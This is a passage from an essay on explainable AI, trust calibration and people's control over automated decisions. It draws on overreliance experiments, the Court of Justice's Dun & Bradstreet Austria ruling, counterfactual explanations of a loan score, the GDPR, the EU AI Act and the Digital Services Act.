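Medical research often has the same weakness. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnosis. In one of those studies, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent when doctors had AI help that included explanations, but the gain may have come from the AI's diagnoses rather than its explanations. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke,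 Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe a better goal than higher trust, which is for clinicians to trust AI enough to feel comfortable using it but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. As *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises their review, clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or lower it. A doctor might therefore trust a poor system with clear explanations more than a good system with confusing ones.

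### Getting people to check

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance in two main ways, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). One is to help people understand the system and how reliable it is, which most explanations try to do. The other is to make people consider the evidence for themselves.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took the second approach in *To Trust or to Think*. They had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface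 by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

Forcing people to decide first is not enough. Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues decided first, but those who then received explanations still gave up many correct answers.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. When checking took about as much work as solving the maze, people tended to accept the answer. They also relied on the AI more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

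This helps to explain the weak results elsewhere. Anyone can see whether a route drawn through a maze reaches the exit, but a loan officer can't check a model's recommendation that way using a feature attribution. Even if the attribution accurately shows that late payments took 60 points off an applicant's score, she learns more about how the model reached its recommendation but not whether the applicant would repay, so she may still be unable to recognise bad advice.

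People might still learn to use such explanations if they found out which advice had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people found out the answers.

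When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination performed an estimated 0.30 standard deviations better than that baseline, though the data are also consistent with no benefit. This result is promising but comes from few studies. None of them varied feedback within the same experiment, so something else may account for the difference.

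Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. A default may come years after the officer's decision, and she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. A lender could instead train its officers on old loans by showing them the model's advice and explanation, asking for a decision, and then revealing whether the borrower repaid. Over enough cases, they might learn which kinds of applicants the model misjudges.

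### The case for relying on tests

If explanations do so little for calibrated trust, perhaps people should decide whether to rely on a system based on how well it performs. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine often works this way already. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody is sure why it works, because they have evidence that both drugs are effective. Treatments based on plausible theories, on the other hand, have sometimes failed when researchers tested them. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, a measured success rate can be a better guide than an explanation. London therefore opposes giving up diagnostic accuracy for explainability, but he wants developers to validate each system for a specific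 purpose and doctors to use it only for that purpose.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a clear enough goal to be worth pursuing for its own sake. People want it as a means to other things, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and they can often pursue those directly. They can be justified in relying on a model because it has proved reliable, even if they can't say how it works. To check for discrimination, they can examine the training data and compare the model's results for different groups.

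Jacovi and colleagues similarly distinguish two sources of warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor's reasoning is sound, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. To trust a model for its reasoning, a person must understand how it really reasons and know what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A patient could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing heart disease without knowing whether the branches made medical sense. For most people in that position, a record of good performance is the better reason to trust the model.

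The experiments give the sceptics more support. In the loan study by He and colleagues, participants across all groups made the correct decision 64.5 percent of the time on average. They would have been correct 70 percent of the time if they had ignored the explanations and accepted all the AI's advice.

Test results don't automatically produce calibrated trust either. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people how confident the AI was in an output made no significant difference to their performance. An officer who knows that a system is wrong 20 percent of the time still doesn't know which fifth of its advice to reject. The sceptics are therefore most convincing about whether an organisation should adopt a system, and have less to offer the person who must decide in each case whether to overrule it.

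### What tests leave out

Test results justify relying on a system only if future cases resemble the ones in the test. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind this kind of reliance: the test data represent the cases the system will meet, those cases don't change much over time, and the measure captures what people care about. Suppose a lender tests its model on loans from years when few borrowers lost their jobs. The model may score well and then fail in a recession. An analyst who could see that the model gave great weight to current income and very little to savings might predict that failure.

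London and Krishnan could reply that the lender should keep testing the model while it is in use. That works well when outcomes are known quickly, as in weather forecasting, but badly for loans, because the lender may approve thousands more before enough borrowers default to reveal the problem.

The explanation here is for an analyst or auditor with training and time. Most of the experiments tested people making a series of quick decisions, often on unfamiliar tasks. Their results are good evidence that explanations don't reliably help a busy operator spot bad advice, but weak evidence about whether an expert can use explanations to find a fault in a model.

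People affected by a decision also have a claim to reasons, whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate. The applicant who was refused a loan isn't deciding whether to rely on her score, since the lender has already relied on it. She couldn't tell from a low error rate whether her own refusal was a mistake. Coeckelbergh argues that decision-makers owe people an answer, and this would apply to her even if explanations had no effect on how well loan officers did their jobs.

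An explanation can also help someone by lowering her trust. If a lender's letter explaining a decision leads her to find a mistake in her payment record, she has good reason to trust the lender's records less.

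## Whether explanations give people control

An applicant who finds a mistake in her payment record still needs someone at the lender to correct it. Many principles and laws treat transparency as a way to give people control over AI, but "control" can mean any of these:

- choosing whether to use a system, rely on its output or submit to its judgement
- getting an output changed, such as a refusal
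- steering how the system behaves in future, through its settings or its rules

A person can have one of these kinds of control without the others. A loan officer may be allowed to overrule a score of 510 but have no say over the formula, which the lender's managers can change whenever they like. The applicant has the least control. If every nearby lender scores its customers, she can avoid being scored only by not borrowing.

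The information she needs also depends on what she wants to do. To decide whether to apply to this lender, she needs to know that it uses a formula and how often the formula is wrong. To get the lender to change its refusal, she needs the reasons for it. To steer the system, she would need a setting she can change or a say in the rules, which no explanation can provide.

### What the principles promise

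The OECD's clause on challenges is about changing an output, but it covers only the information people need to make a challenge and doesn't require anyone to hear it. UNESCO's Recommendation goes further. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". Someone who can only repeat the decision would not meet that description. But UNESCO sets no deadline and does not say whether the member of staff must give reasons for rejecting a submission.

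UNESCO also accepts, in paragraph 36, that people will sometimes hand over control because a system works well, provided that humans still make that decision. In lending, the lender's managers make it, and they can let a formula refuse applicants without consulting any of them.

The Council of Europe makes the broadest promise, in paragraph 55 of the explanatory report to its treaty. The paragraph says that individual autonomy requires people to have "control over the use and impact" of AI in their lives, and that regulation should let them shape their experiences with it. Taken literally, this would cover choosing, changing and steering, and the applicant could insist that the lender judge her without the formula. But the same report says that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights, so paragraph 55 is better read as a reason for the treaty's rules than as a right she could enforce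 in court. In the more practical paragraph 57, transparency is meant to help people contest "the use or outcomes" of a system, which would let her object to scoring by length of residence as well as to her own score of 510.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. A credit assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy. Her dispute with the firm went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whose ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main authority on what such a firm must explain.

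CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

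In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the firm had not given CK the information she needed to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the firm told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the firm had done enough. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

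That court found clear signs that the firm's information was false. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the disclosed information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

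The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It derived this from the right to contest an automated decision, because people who do not understand the reasons for one cannot contest it properly. The explanation therefore has to be good enough for the person to contest the decision.

The Court held that a firm cannot meet its duty by sending someone just a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a firm must still give an explanation when its system is complicated. The lender's three-input formula might meet this standard if the lender sent it with the applicant's own figures, but the parameters of a neural network would not.

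As an alternative, the Court suggested that the national court in a case like CK's could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court did not require in every case.

The words "actually applied" also rule out some unfaithful explanations. If the Vienna court confirms that the firm's real profile of CK differed from the score it sent her, the firm has to explain the difference. But the Court did not require the firm to give CK enough information to verify the explanation herself.

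### Who decides what is secret

A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the result in advance.

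*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly from a credit agency. That limits what CK gained, but the agency no longer decides alone what it can keep secret. If the lender in the loan example refused to reveal its 40-point penalty, an official could see it and decide whether the applicant needed to know about it.

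The judgment did not give CK a phone contract. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). More than five years after the first court ruled for her, CK had a clearer statement of what the firm owed her. Few people would contest the refusal of a €10-a-month contract for that long.

The GDPR also gives people only a limited right to refuse automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can instead obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A lender that can show its automated scoring is necessary for the contract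 must therefore let an applicant challenge the result, but the applicant cannot refuse to be scored.

A credit agency can't escape these duties by saying that the phone company made the decision. The Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a score counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

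### What would have had to be different

The idea of using counterfactuals to satisfy the GDPR is older than the judgment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without the company disclosing its model. In simplified form, the method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, it would

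minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 560

where x is her data, x′ is an altered version of it, f gives the score and d measures how far apart the two versions are. A computer can search for x′ by trying different inputs, even if nobody can follow how f works.

The applicant earns 30,000, has two late payments on record and has spent three years at her address. Several counterfactuals are true of her:

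| Change to her file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | Refused |
| One late payment | 550 | Refused |
| No late payments | 590 | Accepted |
| Income of 55,000 | 560 | Accepted |
| Eight years at her address | 560 | Accepted |
| One late payment and an income of 35,000 | 560 | Accepted |

The lender has to choose which of these changes to tell her about, and the choice depends on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people typically vary on that input. Suppose the lender's applicants typically vary by 10,000 in income, one late payment and five years at an address. Raising her income to 55,000 is then a change of 2.5 units, removing both late payments is 2, and adding five years at her address is 1. The lender would therefore tell her that she needed eight years at her address, which is the smallest change by this measure but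 would take her five years to make.

The other answers may be no more useful to her. If she did pay late twice, she can't change that. She would have to raise her income by more than 80 percent to reach 55,000.

Acting on a true counterfactual can fail. Suppose she finds a job that pays 55,000 in another city and moves there. Her years at her address fall to zero, so she scores 500 + 110 − 80 + 0 = 530, and the lender refuses her again. After moving, she would need to earn 70,000 to be approved. The original statement was correct, but it assumed that her address would stay the same while her income changed. It also described the formula on the day of the refusal. If the lender raises its cut-off to 580 next year, it can refuse an applicant who has worked her way up to 560, because it never promised to keep the old cut-off.

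Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes that a person could make. They call the ability to get a different result this way "recourse", and they propose checking whether a model leaves some people without it before anyone uses the model. An auditor could run this check on every refused applicant in a lender's files. Someone still has to decide which changes are possible, since a pay rise that is realistic for one applicant may be unrealistic for another.

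If the lender stops counting late payments after three years, and the applicant stays where she is on the same income, she will score 500 + 60 + 60 = 620. The formula does not include that rule, but a letter telling her to wait three years may help her more than any row of the table.

### Correcting an error or changing one's life

The explanation "With no late payments, you would have scored 590" can serve two purposes, depending on whether the loan applicant did pay late. If she has always paid on time, it gives her grounds for contestation, which means challenging an output before someone with the power to change it. She can show that the record is false and that the mistake led to the refusal. The lender then has to correct its file and reverse the decision.

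If she did pay late, she can learn from the same sentence how to do better in future, but the refusal stands and she is the one who has to change. A lender that offers only this kind of advice helps her adapt to its formula, which gives her much less control than a way to challenge it would.

She might also accept that every entry in her file is correct but object to the rule. Perhaps she paid late because she was in hospital, or thinks that moving house has no bearing on whether she repays her debts. Counterfactuals are of little use for this argument because they treat the formula as fixed. Someone who learns only that she would have been approved with an income of 55,000 may never ask whether the lender was right to refuse her.

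A counterfactual can also hide a mistake. If the letter mentions only income, she won't learn that the lender has recorded two late payments, so she won't notice if one of them is false. A letter meant to help her contest the decision should therefore list the data about her and what counted against her, and then add feasible changes. The Court of Justice also distinguishes CK's right to check that her data are correct from her right to an explanation of the logic. The right to check comes from the general right of access to personal data, which supports a further right to have mistakes corrected.

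### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives control mainly to operators. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For a lender, this means that the loan officer must be able to reject the 510. Article 14 gives the applicant no way to make her do so, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that officers will often fail to override a bad output.

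Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the categories of high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 itself does not give her a right to have the decision changed.

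Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. That seems right for fully automated refusals like the applicant's. But the GDPR right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, while Article 86 also covers human decisions that use a system's output. If a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence before deciding to refuse the loan, Article 86 might be the applicant's only right to an explanation under these two laws.

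### When the two articles apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems.

The application date of Article 14 moved with those of the other requirements for high-risk systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's association, Leaseurope, confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Article 14 therefore applies to the lender from 2 December 2027.

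The status of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general start date unchanged at August 2026, so the right formally already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until December 2027, the right therefore probably covers no lending systems.

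On the most plausible reading, an applicant can rely on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027, and then only against a new or significantly changed system. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before that postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. Every scoring system that a lender uses today is in that position. Someone could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists, but the amended Article 111 makes this hard to sustain.

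A private lender that kept its old model could remain exempt from both articles for years, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the cut-off date for existing systems moved along with the deadlines.

The Act might not cover the applicant's formula. The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, excludes simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people, and the EU's definition is very similar. If the lender's staff chose the 40 points by hand, the formula may not legally count as AI. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated decisions of any kind.

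### Settings for recommender systems

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives users some control over recommender systems, which choose and rank the posts, videos or products each person sees. Under Article 27, all but the smallest platforms must describe in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations, why those factors matter, and any options for changing them. The article does not require platforms to offer options, but where there are several, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

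Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. A social network might meet this duty by showing posts from the accounts someone follows, newest first. A person can choose that setting without understanding how the usual ranking works.

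The setting also has to stay as the user left it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court sided with Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and ruled at first instance that Meta had to let users in the Netherlands keep a feed without profiling. Until then, Facebook and Instagram returned to the profiled feed when people closed the app or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal.

A working feed setting changes what people see. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.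 Because the researchers chose the feed, the study shows that the setting had effects, but not that users would have chosen them.

### Real control and the feeling of it

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and paid them more for better predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was imperfect but usually better than they were. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. People seemed to want some control over the forecasts, but it made little difference whether they could change them by a few points or by more.

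The benefit came mostly from getting people to use a good model, so the same offer could do harm with a bad one. The people who benefited were also the ones making the forecasts. If the lender let its officers move any score by five points, the officers might accept the formula more willingly, but an applicant with 510 would still be 45 points short.

A control can please people even if it does nothing. For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built an experimental social media feed with settings that either worked or behaved at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results surprised them, they often blamed themselves. A company that surveyed its users could easily conclude from their satisfaction that it had given them control. To check, it would need to compare what people saw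 before and after they changed a setting.

Research on contestation also mostly measures how people feel, and the results are mixed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan decisions with or without an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. This is a problem for the EU AI Act to the extent that it relies on oversight to reassure the public, though Article 14, which requires the oversight, aims mainly to prevent harm.

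An earlier experiment on social media found no such benefit from appeals. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for users to appeal against the removal of content. None of them made people feel more in control, or see the decision as fairer, than having no appeal. In their appeals, people disputed the particular decision, but many also questioned the use of automation and the purpose of moderating content, objections that an appeal form cannot address if it can only reverse one removal.

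Neither study shows whether contesting a decision gets it corrected. A 2012 study of credit reports by the US Federal Trade Commission provides better evidence, although it has little to do with AI. Researchers helped about a thousand people review their reports and dispute any mistakes. About one in four found an error that might affect their credit score. One in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after they disputed it, and slightly more than one in ten saw their score change.

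Some people can therefore contest their data successfully when the data are visible, the mistake is factual and somebody has a duty to fix it. These participants also had expert help, which most refused applicants lack. Many of the corrections did not change the score, so a person can have her file corrected and still be refused the loan.

### Seeing without power

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes the best-known case against expecting transparency to provide control. It lists ten limits of the idea that looking inside a system is enough to hold it to account. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If people can see that a system harms them but nobody has to respond, the disclosure changes nothing and may make them more cynical. Another is that transparency burdens individuals, who have to find, interpret and act on the information alone.

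CK's case supports Ananny and Crawford. She had a final court ruling in her favour, but the credit agency told her nothing more, and the city then refused to enforce the ruling. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, companies and institutions that make it work, instead of only inside it. In CK's case, that would have meant examining the phone operator, the credit agency and the city office, as well as the agency's formula.

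The usual reply is that an explanation is necessary for control, but not sufficient. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, describes explanation as "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. The Court of Justice uses the same reasoning to derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest.

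People often need an explanation to exercise control. The loan applicant can't dispute a late payment that she doesn't know is on her record, so to correct an error she needs to know what the lender relied on. Other kinds of control depend less on explanation. A Facebook user can switch off profiling without knowing how the ranking works. An applicant with a right to human review can ask a loan officer to look at her file again before anyone has explained the score. A regulator needs to understand the formula to order the lender to stop counting years at an address, but every future applicant then benefits without having to understand it or even read their letter.
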